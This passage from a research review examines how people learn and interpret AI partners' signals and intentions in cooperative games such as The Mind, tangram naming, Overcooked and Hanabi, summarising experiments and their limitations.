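Both declines in people's error rates are statistically significant (p = 0.011 and 0.014). The programs' error rates changed by less than 1.5 points, so the researchers attribute most of the improvement to the people. But the programs' adaptation may also have contributed, because a program that speeds up to match an impatient person gives that person fewer chances to play too early. The linear program with a fixed tempo provides better evidence because it couldn't adapt, and people's success rate with it still rose over the game (p < 0.01).

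Some of the improvement may be general practice. People's success rates tended to rise with all five programs, including the random one, whose pauses carried no information about its cards. The first and last thirds also differ in difficulty, because a player's first 18 cards come from levels one to six and the last 18 from levels nine and ten, when both players start with more cards. People also tended to play faster over time with the two Bayesian programs, but neither trend was significant (p = 0.08 and 0.35). Because no two people played together, the experiment cannot show whether a program's timing is harder to learn than a person's.

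To find out how people decided when to play, the researchers fitted six models to each game and chose the one that fitted best after a penalty for extra adjustable parameters. In games with the random program or the fixed linear one, they most often chose a model in which the person waits about the same time whatever the cards. In games with the other three programs, they most often chose Bayesian models, which suggests that people in those games treated silence as evidence. However, each person had only one partner, so the comparison is between different groups of people. The best of the six models can also be a poor description of what people did.

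When asked afterwards about their strategy, 33 of the 150 people described paying attention to their partner's timing and 10 described counting or timing their plays. Another 35 said they waited longer for higher cards. One person had paused between cards to get the partner to slow down, using the wait as a signal to the AI as well as reading the AI's waits.

GPT-6 adapted less than people did, but the evidence for this is weaker than the table may suggest. GPT-6 played ten games with each program instead of 30, and its error rate with the Bayesian program fell by 2.8 points, compared with 3.9 for people. It also had less room to improve, because it started with fewer errors than people ended with. Among the other AI players, only GPT-5.6-luna became both faster and more successful over the game. This happened when it operated the game through the screen, as people did, and neither change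 was significant.

These AI players were in the human's position, but their timing matters to anyone who might partner with one. Language models that play by text do not experience a pause, so the researchers repeatedly told them how long they had waited and asked whether to wait longer or play. Asking every half second instead of every second could substantially change how long a model waited, and smaller models were affected most. A person could misread such a model's pauses after a change of prompt, as with o4-mini's discards in Hanabi.

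### Agreeing on names for tangrams

The tangram game requires a pair to find a separate name for every figure, whereas in The Mind the same waiting rule applies to every card. Jones and colleagues first had 109 students play 50 turns each with either another student or GPT-5, without telling them which kind of partner they had. The partners took turns as director and matcher, and both saw the right answer after each turn. Each of the ten figures came up once in every block of ten turns. Pairs of GPT-5 copies also played the game.

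| Pair | Accuracy in first block | Accuracy by the end | Words per description by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

The mixed pairs learned, gaining about 16 points. The GPT-5 pairs started at almost the same level but reached 86 per cent by the second block, so a poor start does not explain why the mixed pairs ended so far behind.

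One difference between human pairs and GPT-5 pairs was how they described the figures. An analogical description says what a figure resembles, such as "the ice skater", while a geometric one lists its shapes and their positions, such as a diamond above a large triangle. A language model that the researchers used to sort the descriptions classed 68 per cent of those from human pairs as analogical, compared with 5 per cent from GPT-5 pairs, which almost always used geometry alone or mixed it with analogy. An analogy is short and easy to remember, but it works only if the matcher sees the same resemblance. A geometric description depends less on imagination, but the matcher has to check several details against ten similar figures.

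GPT-5 also seems to have had trouble keeping wording that worked. The researchers measured reuse as the number of words shared by two successive descriptions of a figure, divided by the number of distinct words across both. For example, going from "leaping dancer" to "dancer leaping left" gives 2/3. Human pairs rose from about 0.23 to 0.43, while mixed pairs started at the same level and reached only 0.30.

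In most pairings of director and matcher, the director reused more of the previous wording if it had led the matcher to the right figure. The exception was GPT-5 describing a figure to a person, where the difference was not significant (p = 0.307). This suggests one reason people learned slowly, though it does not prove that GPT-5 ignored whether its descriptions had worked. Learning what a phrase refers to helps a person little if the AI describes the figure differently next time.

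### Who misunderstood whom

The mixed pairs' 70 per cent accuracy combines turns on which the person interpreted GPT-5's description with turns on which GPT-5 interpreted the person's. People might have been right 90 per cent of the time and GPT-5 50 per cent, or the reverse. Only the turns on which people interpreted GPT-5's descriptions can show whether they understand an AI.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, kept the roles of director and matcher fixed, so their results separate the two. The director described 12 baskets in a set order, and the matcher picked them out of a larger collection. The partners could chat freely and played four rounds, with the baskets in a new order each time. The AI was GPT-5.2.

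When people matched baskets to GPT-5.2's descriptions, they were right about 85 per cent of the time in the first round, at least as often as people working from a human partner's descriptions, who started at 80 per cent. Accuracy then rose above 90 per cent in human pairs, but fell by about 15 points a round when GPT-5.2 gave the descriptions.

Misinterpretation by the human matchers does not fully explain this decline, because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order after the first round. In one dialogue, it described a basket shaped like a cat's head when the next basket was a deep, rounded one with a dark handle. A person who interpreted such a description correctly would still get the answer wrong. GPT-5.2 also added more and more new wording in later rounds, so people had little chance to learn its names for the baskets. Some people asked for clarification at first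 but then appeared to give up.

When people gave the descriptions and GPT-5.2 did the matching, accuracy started lower than in any other kind of pair and did not improve. The people shortened their descriptions over the rounds, and one adopted the AI's phrase "little feet" for a rabbit-shaped basket. These low scores reflect GPT-5.2's difficulty in understanding people and do not measure how well people understood it.

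Accuracy also fell among pairs of GPT-5.2 copies, from 92 to 77 per cent, whereas Jones and colleagues' GPT-5 pairs had reached 99. Researchers from both teams investigated the disagreement in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), which used the baskets again but tested only AI pairs. They compared a prompt that asked the models to be concise but informative with one that ordered them to shorten their descriptions from round to round. With the first prompt, pairs of the newer GPT-5.5 used about 710 words a round. The second cut this by 76 per cent, and accuracy in the last round was still 97.5 per cent.

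Accuracy was high with either prompt, so the general advice does not by itself explain the earlier decline. The follow-up also showed the models the images and results from previous rounds again, which the original basket experiment had not done. Without those images, GPT-5.2 could reread its old descriptions but could not check which baskets they referred to. This may have contributed to the mistakes when GPT-5.2 directed people, but the follow-up did not test it separately.

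### A partner that writes more like a person

Jones and colleagues ran a second tangram experiment to find out whether GPT-5's style was the problem. They told it to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They adjusted this "humanlike" prompt in games between GPT-5 copies until the descriptions resembled those of human pairs. Then 142 people played with another person, GPT-5 with the original prompt, or GPT-5 with the new prompt.

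The new prompt shortened mixed pairs' messages to the length of human pairs' messages, and GPT-5 reused more of its wording after a success. Mixed pairs were also more accurate than with the original prompt, though the evidence for this is modest (p = 0.04). They were still much less accurate than human pairs and repeated less of each other's wording. Message length, kind of description and failure to keep successful wording therefore cannot explain the whole gap.

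Of the 39 people who played with the humanlike GPT-5, 59 per cent thought it was human, compared with 12 per cent for the original prompt and 84 per cent for real people. They identified the humanlike version no better than they would have by guessing. As in Liang and colleagues' Hanabi study, these judgements do not measure understanding. Most people thought the humanlike partner was human even though one side often failed to understand the other. A person who makes that mistake may also expect the partner to see the figures as another person would.

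In the basket experiment, GPT-5.2 wrote long descriptions and kept asking for confirmation, and people seldom mistook it for a human. On a scale from 0 ("definitely AI") to 100 ("definitely human"), they rated it about 13 on average, compared with 77 for human partners.

### An AI trained to keep useful names

People can learn an AI's names for images when the AI has been trained to settle on good ones. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 to describe images to a listener. In simulated games, the model produced four descriptions of the same image, and a second model guessed which image each one described. The training favoured the shortest description that led to a correct guess, and never directly rewarded the model for repeating its earlier words.

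Human listeners then played with the trained model, which described each of four images five times per game. Over a game with photographs, the model's messages became 41 per cent shorter and the listeners' success rose by about 15 per cent. With tangrams, the messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. The model increasingly reused its own words, and by the end people responded to it faster than to models without this training.

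The rewards for success and brevity both mattered. A version rewarded only for success was more accurate with people but needed much longer messages. A simulated listener paired with a version rewarded only for brevity did little better than chance on the photographs.

In these games, the person interpreted the AI on every turn, so the rising success is more direct evidence of people learning an AI's signals than the mixed pairs' scores in the GPT-5 experiment. The task was also easier, because listeners chose among four images instead of ten and never had to make the AI understand them.

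### Why people learned some signals and not others

When a partner in The Mind follows a fixed rule, a person can learn from every card and apply that to the next, whereas learning a partner's name for one tangram does not help with the other nine. GPT-5 described a figure on only half of the 50 turns, so a person saw its description of any one figure two or three times on average. Listeners in Vaduguru and colleagues' games saw five descriptions of each image, and the wording became more consistent over time. People can therefore learn verbal signals from an AI, but they probably need the wording to repeat.

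Jones and colleagues suggest that a pair also needs compatible ways of seeing the figures. Two copies of GPT-5 share their training, which could explain why they went from 56 to 99 per cent while mixed pairs did not. Differences in how people and GPT-5 see the figures could also explain why the humanlike prompt helped so little, since a short analogy doesn't help someone who can't see the resemblance. The tangram version of the Gemma model fits this account, because its makers had first adapted its vision using descriptions that people wrote. But nobody measured whether people and GPT-5 saw the same things in the figures. One test would have GPT-5 use a fixed name for each figure throughout a game while the person only interprets. If people still confused the figures after several repetitions, unstable wording could not be the reason.

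People improved in The Mind with a linear program that never adjusted, so one-sided adaptation is a less convincing explanation on its own. It matters more when both partners propose names, because a name becomes shared only if the other partner adopts it. In the mixed tangram pairs, people often suggested short names that GPT-5 did not adopt. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to one another, which gave short names less chance to develop. Zeng and colleagues cite a similar imbalance in a puzzle task with the older GPT-4.1, where people adopted the AI's expressions more often than it adopted theirs.

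## Asking players what the AI intends, and telling them

The scores, plays and descriptions from these games show how people use an AI partner's signals. To find out what people believe the AI is trying to do, researchers can show them its behaviour and ask. They can also tell some players what the AI is about to do and see whether those players cooperate better than players who have to work it out for themselves.

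### When people see a purpose at all

An AI partner in Hanabi or Overcooked usually has no face or voice, so players have to judge it by its moves. Utrecht University's *Perceiving Intentions in Artificial Agents*, a doctoral project by Timea Nagy with Ruud Custers and Baptist Liefooghe, concerns this situation. According to the job advertisement, IamExpat's *PhD on Intentional Actions in Algorithms* (2024), the project aims to develop a psychological model of how people infer intentions from behaviour and to test whether seeing an AI as intentional changes how people interact with it. Both pages describe plans and give no results, so the evidence on specific cues comes from other laboratories.

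Even a plain geometric shape can look as if it has intentions. *Conveying Intention by Motions With Awareness of Information Asymmetry* lists properties that earlier studies linked to this impression: the shape seems to pursue a goal, behaves rationally, starts moving by itself or breaks Newton's laws. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes another cue, from the psychologist Fritz Heider. Someone who fails to reach a goal one way will try another, unlike a rolling stone. A player sees this cue when an AI cook's path is blocked and it walks round the counter to the same pot.

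Ji, Ward and Green (2023), in *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality*, studied on-screen displays in which one disc (the "wolf") chased another (the "sheep") among distracting discs. Studies of this kind often use a simple "heat-seeking" wolf. Ji and colleagues also used more complex chasing, which, according to their title, gave an impression of intention too.

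A player may see that an agent has a goal without thinking that it wants to communicate. In *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent*, Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues (2025) tested when people think an agent's gaze is meant to communicate. The 160 participants were supposedly building something out of blocks with a human-like figure on the screen. On each trial the figure looked at a block, then at either the participant or another block, and then either back at the first block or at a different one. The participant decided whether the figure was asking for a block or only looking around. The table shows how often people gave it a block.

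| Second glance | Third glance returned to the first block | Third glance went to a different block |
|---|---|---|
| At the participant | 98% | 77% |
| At another block | 61% | 40% |

These figures combine trials in which people were told the eye movements came from a human with trials in which they were told an AI had generated them.

Eye contact had the larger effect, but returning to the same block added about 20 percentage points with or without eye contact. A partner with no eyes could still use repetition. For example, an AI cook might step towards the onions, step back and step towards them again, much as players in the stick-man game ran back and forth to show they had no red square. Hechler and colleagues did not test movements of that kind.

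People also responded fastest when both cues were present, handing over the block after about 0.6 seconds on average. With neither cue, they took about 0.7 seconds to refuse and 0.9 seconds to hand it over. Hechler and colleagues treat a faster response as a sign of greater certainty.

Even with neither cue, people saw a request 40 per cent of the time, and some saw requests much more readily than others. The figure on the screen followed a script and didn't need a block, so no answer was right or wrong. The experiment therefore shows what makes people see a message, but not whether they can tell a real message from an accident.

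### Guessing which goal the AI is pursuing

Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, defined an AI's intention as the goal it is trying to reach on a grid. They showed people some of the AI's moves and asked which goal it was heading for, a question with a correct answer.

Their model of people's guesses extends level-k reasoning, an idea from economics that classifies players by how deeply they reason about each other. A level-0 player ignores the other player. A level-1 player assumes the other is at level 0, a level-2 player assumes level 1, and so on. In the standard version, a level-0 player always makes the best move for its own goal, which on a grid means taking the shortest route.

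People often don't take the shortest route. Yu and colleagues had 190 people play 30 grid games each and told them which goal to reach. Assuming they would take the shortest route predicted 45 per cent of their moves in a held-out test set, while a neural network trained to imitate other participants predicted 79 per cent. The researchers therefore used such a network as their level-0 player and called it "behavioural level-0".

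A person at behavioural level 1 interprets the AI's moves as if they came from an ordinary, imperfect player who is ignoring their partner:

B(goal | moves) ∝ λ(goal) × π(first move | position, goal) × π(second move | position, goal) × …

Here λ(goal) is how likely the goal seemed at the start, and π is the probability that the imagined player would make each move if it had that goal. This is the same calculation as in inverse planning, except that the planner imitates how people actually move.

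Suppose the AI seems equally likely to be heading for a star or a triangle, and its first step is on the shortest route to the triangle but not to the star. An observer who expects perfect routes becomes almost certain that the goal is the triangle. But suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary players would take that step 50 per cent of the time when heading for the triangle and 30 per cent of the time when heading for the star. The probability of the triangle then rises only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.63.

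To test the model, Yu and colleagues asked 200 people to watch 25 sequences of moves each and choose between two goals. The table shows how well three methods predicted their choices.

| Method of predicting a person's choice | Choices predicted correctly | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard level-1 model | 49.8% | 0.93 |
| Behavioural level-1 model | 57.6% | 0.75 |
| Assume that the person names the true goal | 59.4% | 0.66 |

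The behavioural model did better than the standard one, which did no better than chance, but it is still a weak account of what individuals think. Simply assuming that people would answer correctly would predict their choices slightly better than the model did. Cross-entropy penalises confident errors. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, a model that always gave 50–50 odds would score about 0.69, which is better than either level-1 model.

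The last row also shows that people named the AI's true goal 59.4 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. Yu and colleagues conclude that people are generally poor at inferring another agent's goal, but some of the difficulty may come from ambiguous moves. If the first half of a route suits both goals equally well, even a perfect observer can only guess. The results do not show how well a perfect observer would have done.

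This kind of inference looked much more reliable in Baker and colleagues' maze experiment, but their model predicted the average of many people's ratings, and the aliens' paths included detours chosen to distinguish the goals. A person playing with an AI has only their own judgement, and the AI's moves may be less informative.

### Moves chosen to be understood

An AI can make its goal easier to guess by choosing moves that would make little sense for any other goal. This is called legible planning, and Yu and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "explicable". They trained an AI to reach its goal and gave it a bonus when the belief model could infer that goal from its moves.

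Another 300 people then each watched one of four AIs make sequences of four to eight moves. Two of the AIs were not designed to be understood. One took the shortest route, and the other imitated human movement. People identified their goals about 55 to 60 per cent of the time. They did significantly better with the two AIs trained to be explicable, and best with the one that used the behavioural belief model.

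A belief model that predicted individual guesses poorly was still useful for choosing moves, probably because choosing moves is easier. The AI does not need to know what a particular person will think about an ambiguous route if it can avoid such routes.

For the main experiment, Yu and colleagues put 400 people on an eight-by-eight grid with an AI partner. Each player could reach one star and one triangle of their own. Both moved at the same time without communicating, and they scored only if they reached the same shape without colliding. Each person played 30 games with one of five AIs:

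- one trained by self-play
- one trained with the network that imitated human movement
- two trained with varied groups of artificial partners
- one trained with a simulated person who inferred the AI's goal and acted on it

People scored highest with the belief-based AI, significantly higher than with the AI trained with the imitation network (p < 0.0001). The self-play AI did worse than all the others. These three AIs ranked in the same order in a simpler game with 300 more people.

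In simulations where the simulated person inferred the AI's goal, the belief-based AI scored 0.77 and the imitation-trained AI scored 0.66. When the simulated person ignored the AI's moves, the belief-based AI scored lower than the imitation-trained AI, 0.58 to 0.63. Its training therefore helped only when the partner took its moves into account. The training also helped with real people, which suggests that they may have been inferring the AI's goal too.

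One layout of the grid shows how this could work. The belief-based AI began by moving upwards, towards its star, and 10 of its 12 human partners also went to the star. The self-play AI moved downwards, which did not clearly favour either goal, and only 5 of its 13 partners ended up at the same shape as the AI. The researchers picked this layout to illustrate a large difference, and few people played it. In another layout, most of the AIs stayed where they were until the person showed a clear preference, and the belief-based AI had almost no advantage over the self-play one.

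In that second layout, the pair could succeed without the person inferring the AI's goal, because the AI was inferring the person's. This makes some of the other evidence harder to interpret. Across all five AIs, Yu and colleagues could predict 73 per cent of people's moves if they first inferred a goal from the AI's behaviour, compared with 61 per cent if they assigned the person a goal at random. This improvement could arise because people followed the AI's lead, or because the AI followed theirs and its moves therefore revealed their goals. Pausing some games after a few moves and asking people to name the AI's goal would help to separate the two explanations.

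### Telling players what the AI is about to do

Designers can have the AI state its plan instead of making its moves easier to interpret. Berberian, Le Guillou and Pagliari (2023), in *Communicating AI intentions to boost Human AI cooperation*, tested this in three experiments with Overcooked. Throughout the game, one randomly assigned group saw the recipe and actions the AI was going to carry out, and the other did not. Each human-AI pair had 50 seconds per game to complete as many recipes as possible.

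| Experiment | People | Effect on behaviour and score | Effect on people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Fewer key presses, no improvement in score | More trust, and more credit for the AI's contribution |
| 2 | 68 | More actions spent passing items to the AI, and a lower score | More trust |
| 3 | 100 | Not the focus of the experiment | More responsibility for success when the AI could not manage alone |

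In the first experiment, people who could see the AI's intentions scored about the same as those who could not, but with fewer key presses (p = 0.046). They may have wasted fewer movements or left more of the work to the AI. Berberian and colleagues favoured cooperation as the explanation, and for the second experiment they added a way to hand items to the AI. The informed group used a larger share of its actions to hand over items (p = 0.003), but its teams scored significantly worse than the uninformed teams.

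The researchers attribute the lost points to the AI, which was not very good at the game. Handing an onion to a slow cook slows the team down, even if the person knows exactly what the cook will do with it. If this explanation is right, people understood the announcements, and the team lost points because they acted on them. Repeating the experiment with a strong and a weak AI would test this explanation. Reading the display may also have distracted people from cooking, which matters when a game lasts less than a minute.

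The third experiment examined people's sense of control. In half the games, both players could reach all the ingredients. In the other half, only the person could reach some of them, so the AI could not finish the recipes without help. Knowing the AI's intentions made people feel more responsible for success in the games where the AI needed their help. Their sense of control also more closely matched how the game went, rising in successful games and falling in games that did not go smoothly.

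None of the reported measures (scores, key presses, passes and ratings) tests whether people understood the AI's intentions. A person could pass more onions because the display made the AI seem like a teammate, without noticing which recipe it was making. The results also don't show how much the uninformed group had already worked out by watching the AI. If an AI always makes soup in the same order, an experienced player may learn nothing new from a display.

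### When the AI also reasons about the person

In all these experiments, the person has to understand the AI. In mutual theory of mind, the AI also reasons about the person, and a language model can put its conclusions into words. An AI that identifies what its partner has misunderstood could, in principle, choose a clearer explanation.

*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined four techniques that improve language models' scores on written theory-of-mind tests, in which a model reads a story and answers questions about what the characters believe. Two of the techniques change the prompt, for example by telling the model to take another person's perspective, and the other two train the model further. The researchers applied them to GPT-4o and a small Llama model, both now old, and measured how well the models worked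 in conversations.

None of the techniques produced a statistically significant improvement on tasks with a definite goal, such as mathematics, programming and editing a document. In one set of simulated conversations, GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 83.2 per cent without the techniques and 83.4 per cent with the best one. The techniques helped GPT-4o in emotional support conversations, but when 100 people ranked the models' replies in such conversations, the gains were often too small for them to notice.

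The people in Gong and colleagues' study did not play a game with the AI or say what they thought it intended, so the results do not show whether a language model with better theory of mind is easier to understand. They do show that a high score on a written test is poor evidence that a model will be a better partner on a shared task. *ToM4AI 2025*, a volume of workshop papers (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), includes a proposal to test both partners with the party game Wavelength. One player sees a target on a scale, such as from "cold" to "hot", and gives a clue to help the other guess where it is. The distance between the guess and the target shows how differently the two players read the clue, and the partners can swap roles to test understanding in each direction.

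### How a question can create the answer

Asking people about an AI's intention tells them that it may have one. Yu and colleagues' participants had to choose between two goals, so even someone who thought the AI was wandering aimlessly had to name one. Hechler and colleagues' participants could decide that the figure was not asking for anything, but the instructions had already suggested that it might be.

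In *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer* (2018), participants watched videos of an agent frame by frame and estimated the probability of each intention it might have. Two participants treated the agent's starting position as a clue, even though the researchers had told them it was random and unrelated to the agent's intention. The researchers excluded these answers from the analysis because the study was about inference from actions. In a game, though, such players would be among the most likely to find a message in an AI's random move.

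People may tend to see intention even without such a question. *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited* (2025) describes a general tendency to see ambiguous human actions as deliberate. In its experiment, people watched a finger attached to a device that could pull it, and judged whether each movement was intentional. They more often said yes when the finger's posture suited the action's final goal. The study used human hands, so the tendency may be weaker or stronger with an AI's moves.

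Researchers can measure how often people see goals that aren't there by including an AI that moves at random and allowing the answer "no particular goal". If people attribute goals to the random AI as often as to the purposeful one, their answers are little evidence that they can detect intentions. Researchers could also test whether asking the question changes how people play by interrupting only half of the participants to ask it, then comparing the two groups' next moves.

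In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, Datteri (2026) criticises questionnaires that ask people to choose between descriptions of a robot with and without mental states. Such questionnaires can show that people attribute mental states to the robot, but not whether they also expect it to act rationally on them. A player needs that expectation to predict an AI partner's actions from its intentions. Someone may agree that an AI cook "wants" to make soup and still have no idea whether it will go for an onion or a dish. Asking players to predict the AI's next move avoids some of this difficulty, because researchers can check the answer and need not mention intentions, but a player could still answer correctly out of habit.

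### Whether a stated intention is true and arrives in time

An announcement can help only if it matches what the AI then does. This is harder to ensure with a learned agent, which has no written plan to display. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* suggests that some internal states of artificial systems share properties with simple intentions, because the systems use them to correct or adjust their actions. It also warns that people are sometimes deluded when they attribute intentions to such systems.

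*Intentional policy graphs* describes a method that derives an agent's intentions from its behaviour and gives each one a numerical value. In one situation, the method assigns a value of 0.82 to the "desire to service" of an agent designed to work with people. Its explanation for the agent's next action is that the action has a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01 in that desire. The method reports an intention only if its value reaches a threshold that the designer sets. A low threshold would give players more announcements, but more of them would be wrong, while a high one would leave players without information for much of the game.

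How much a display of the AI's goal helps players depends on its timing as well as its accuracy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a player who only watches the AI guesses its goal correctly 60% of the time. The designers add a display that is right 90% of the time, but half the time it appears after the player has committed to a move. If the player believes the display whenever it arrives in time, they will act on the right goal 75% of the time (half of 90 plus half of 60). If the display is right only 50% of the time, that falls to 55%, which is worse than having no display.

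Legible movement has the advantage of showing the AI's intention through the move itself, but the first few steps must already distinguish the possible goals, and the clearest route may be longer than the shortest one. A written plan can appear before the AI moves, but it can go out of date, for example if the player takes the last dish while the AI is still announcing that it will fetch one. An AI that changes its plan often would have to update the display just as often, and the player would have to keep reading it.

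The rules of Hanabi and The Mind prohibit an AI partner from announcing its intentions. Designers have to convey them through the AI's hints in Hanabi and how long it waits before playing a card in The Mind, and then find out whether people interpret them correctly.

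## Players' ratings and accounts of their AI partners

After a game, players can say whether they liked and trusted their AI partner and felt they understood it. In two Hanabi experiments, people rated a learned agent far below a rule-based one. In the first experiment, their scores with the two agents did not differ detectably, so scores do not explain the preference there.

### Similar scores and a clear preference

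Siu and colleagues ran the first experiment over video calls with 29 adults. Each person played three games with one agent and then three with the other. One was a learned agent trained with Other-Play, and the other was SmartBot, a rule-based agent written by Arthur O'Dwyer. At the time, Other-Play had the highest scores with unfamiliar AI partners, and SmartBot had the highest self-play score of any rule-based agent, 23.0 points. The researchers varied which agent came first and did not tell players which one they had. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it, because its designers had built it to play with unfamiliar partners.

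After each game, players rated 12 statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The statements included "I understand the agent's intentions", "The agent and I have good teamwork" and "I do not trust the agent". After all six games, the players compared the two agents directly.

The choice of agent had no detectable effect on scores (p = 0.71). That doesn't prove the agents were equally good with people, since 29 players is a small sample and some decks are much harder than others. One person's totals with the two agents differed by 57 points out of a possible 75. Scores rose in the second set of games (p = 0.009), whichever agent came second.

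In direct comparisons, people favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. They preferred it, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also rated it as more reliable, as having a better grasp of the game and as the better Hanabi player, although the scores did not clearly support that last judgement. Their answers to the eighth question, about mental effort, showed no clear difference.

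Even people who did very well with Other-Play preferred SmartBot. The three players who reached 24 points in at least one game with Other-Play all gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. The table also lists Participant 2, who had the highest combined total in the experiment.

| Participant | Three-game total with Other-Play | Three-game total with SmartBot | Preference (7 = strongly prefers SmartBot) |
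|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 54 | 6 |
| 6 | 57 | 28 | 7 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | 7 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | 7 |

Three of these four played with Other-Play first, so practice should have helped their scores with SmartBot instead. A pair is also unlikely to reach 24 points if the person keeps misusing the partner's hints. These players could evidently use much of the information in Other-Play's hints, but they still disliked it. They may have relied mostly on the literal content of the hints, so their scores do not show that they understood why Other-Play gave them.

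Across all the games, players' ratings of how well the team had played correlated with the score at only about 0.28, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation. Their ratings of the agent's own play did not correlate significantly with the score.

### Why experienced players disliked the learned agent

Siu and colleagues asked players how experienced they were at Hanabi and divided them into 19 experts and 10 novices. The two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings, but the experts rated Other-Play much lower than the novices did. The gap was more than one standard deviation, which is large for a questionnaire, on understanding the agent's intentions, feeling understood, teamwork and comfort.

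Those comparisons seem to treat each person's ratings of three games as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. However, a separate analysis that accounted for repeated ratings also found that the gap between the agents depended on experience, both for understanding the agent's intentions (p = 0.024) and for feeling understood (p = 0.002).

The researchers suggest an explanation based on the work of the psychologist Gary Klein. Experts often decide quickly because they recognise a familiar situation and know what usually works. An experienced Hanabi player may know at once what most partners would mean by a hint. If the AI uses hints differently, that knowledge becomes useless or misleading, whereas a novice has fewer expectations for the AI to violate.

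Human players commonly agree on conventions before a game and discuss afterwards what went wrong. Other-Play training does not prepare an agent for partners who expect this, because it assumes that the partner learned in the same way. Some Other-Play agents also use private codes that a person would need many games to discover.

Siu and colleagues found that experience correlated significantly with scores in the SmartBot games (0.25) but not in the Other-Play games (0.19). These correlations are too close to show that experience helped more with one agent than the other.

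The players' comments point to a different source of annoyance. After Other-Play had failed to act on several hints, one person complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." This complaint is about how the AI responded to the player's hints, and someone who had correctly interpreted all of the AI's hints could still make it. Another participant got a headache from the stress of the AI's bad play, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where several of the researchers worked.

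Some players stopped trying to cooperate with the Other-Play agent and then reported little mental effort, which may be why effort ratings did not differ between the agents. A designer who saw only those ratings might conclude that the AI was easy to play with.

The wording and timing of a question also affected the answers. After individual games, ratings of "I do not trust the agent" did not differ significantly between the agents, but at the end people said they trusted SmartBot more. They may have needed all six games to form an opinion, or may have found it easier to compare two partners than to rate one.

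### Obvious mistakes and puzzling moves

Siu's team later ran a larger Hanabi experiment with 241 participants. The researchers compared people's preferences with measures of the agents that could be calculated without human players. According to the summary in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, people judged agents more negatively if the agents made dominated moves, which lose a playable card or a life.

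A move is dominated if another available move would be at least as good whatever the hidden cards are, and better in some cases. For example, if the red stack is empty and the AI discards a card it knows is the red 1, the person can see that this was a mistake without working out what the AI intended. In 2021, Siu and colleagues proposed filters to block "obvious" mistakes and larger penalties in training for "trust-breaking" moves. Such changes could make an agent more popular without making its hints easier to interpret.

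Participants in the larger experiment could also press a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. Each mark applies to a particular move, while a questionnaire at the end combines dozens of moves into one answer. However, a mark doesn't show whether the player thought the AI had made a mistake, was following a plan they couldn't see, or was choosing at random.

Each explanation gives the player a reason to respond differently, and researchers could check each one against the game record.

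| What the player thinks happened | A sensible response | What researchers could check |
|---|---|---|
| The AI made a mistake | Keep using its hints, but rely on it less when a life is at stake | Whether a clearly better move was available |
| The AI has a hidden plan | Wait, and watch for the same move in a similar position | Whether the AI makes that move consistently in such positions |
| The AI is choosing at random | Use only the literal content of its hints | Whether its choices depend on the person's hidden cards |

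A player may mistake a private code for random play, or random play for a code. In both cases they might press the button and give the AI a low rating, so neither measure would distinguish the two errors. Asking players "What do you think it was trying to do?" after some of the marked moves would distinguish them.

Siu and colleagues compare the comments about Other-Play to those of people who played the video game Dota 2 with OpenAI Five, a learned system. Those players did not immediately understand the system's style, even though it worked.

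### Scales for cooperativity and teaming

Siu and colleagues took most of the statements they used from earlier research on how smoothly people and robots work together. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* introduces two questionnaires for cooperation with AI, each with a matching version for human partners. People rate each item from 1 ("completely disagree") to 6 ("completely agree").

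The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how capable and cooperative a partner seemed during one interaction. Its items come from eight qualities of a good partner in a joint activity, such as showing what it is doing, being dependable and responding to guidance. Two of the items are "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve" and "I had the feeling that the agent was dependable."

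The Teaming Perception Scale measures whether the person felt part of a team. Its nine items cover the team as a whole ("The agent and I were a team"), the person's own contribution ("I supported the agent") and the partner's contribution ("The agent supported me").

The researchers tested both scales with 94 students, who played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person and two AI agents, Piers and Rainbow. Piers followed rules that came from human play, and Rainbow had learned the game by playing with Piers. The researchers varied the order of the partners but always put the two agents in the same session. After the two games with each partner, players learned whether it was a human or an AI and then filled in the questionnaires.

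| Average rating (1 to 6) | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity, whole scale | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Made clear what it wanted to achieve | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Was predictable in different situations | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Could use information the player shared | 4.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Teaming: the team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Teaming: the partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
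| Teaming: the player's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The learned agent's cooperativity rating was 1.22 standard deviations below the rule-based agent's and 1.23 below the human partner's. The human partner's rating was only 0.23 standard deviations above the rule-based agent's (p = 0.021). On the teaming scale as a whole, the learned agent again scored more than one standard deviation below each of the others, and the human and rule-based partners did not differ significantly.

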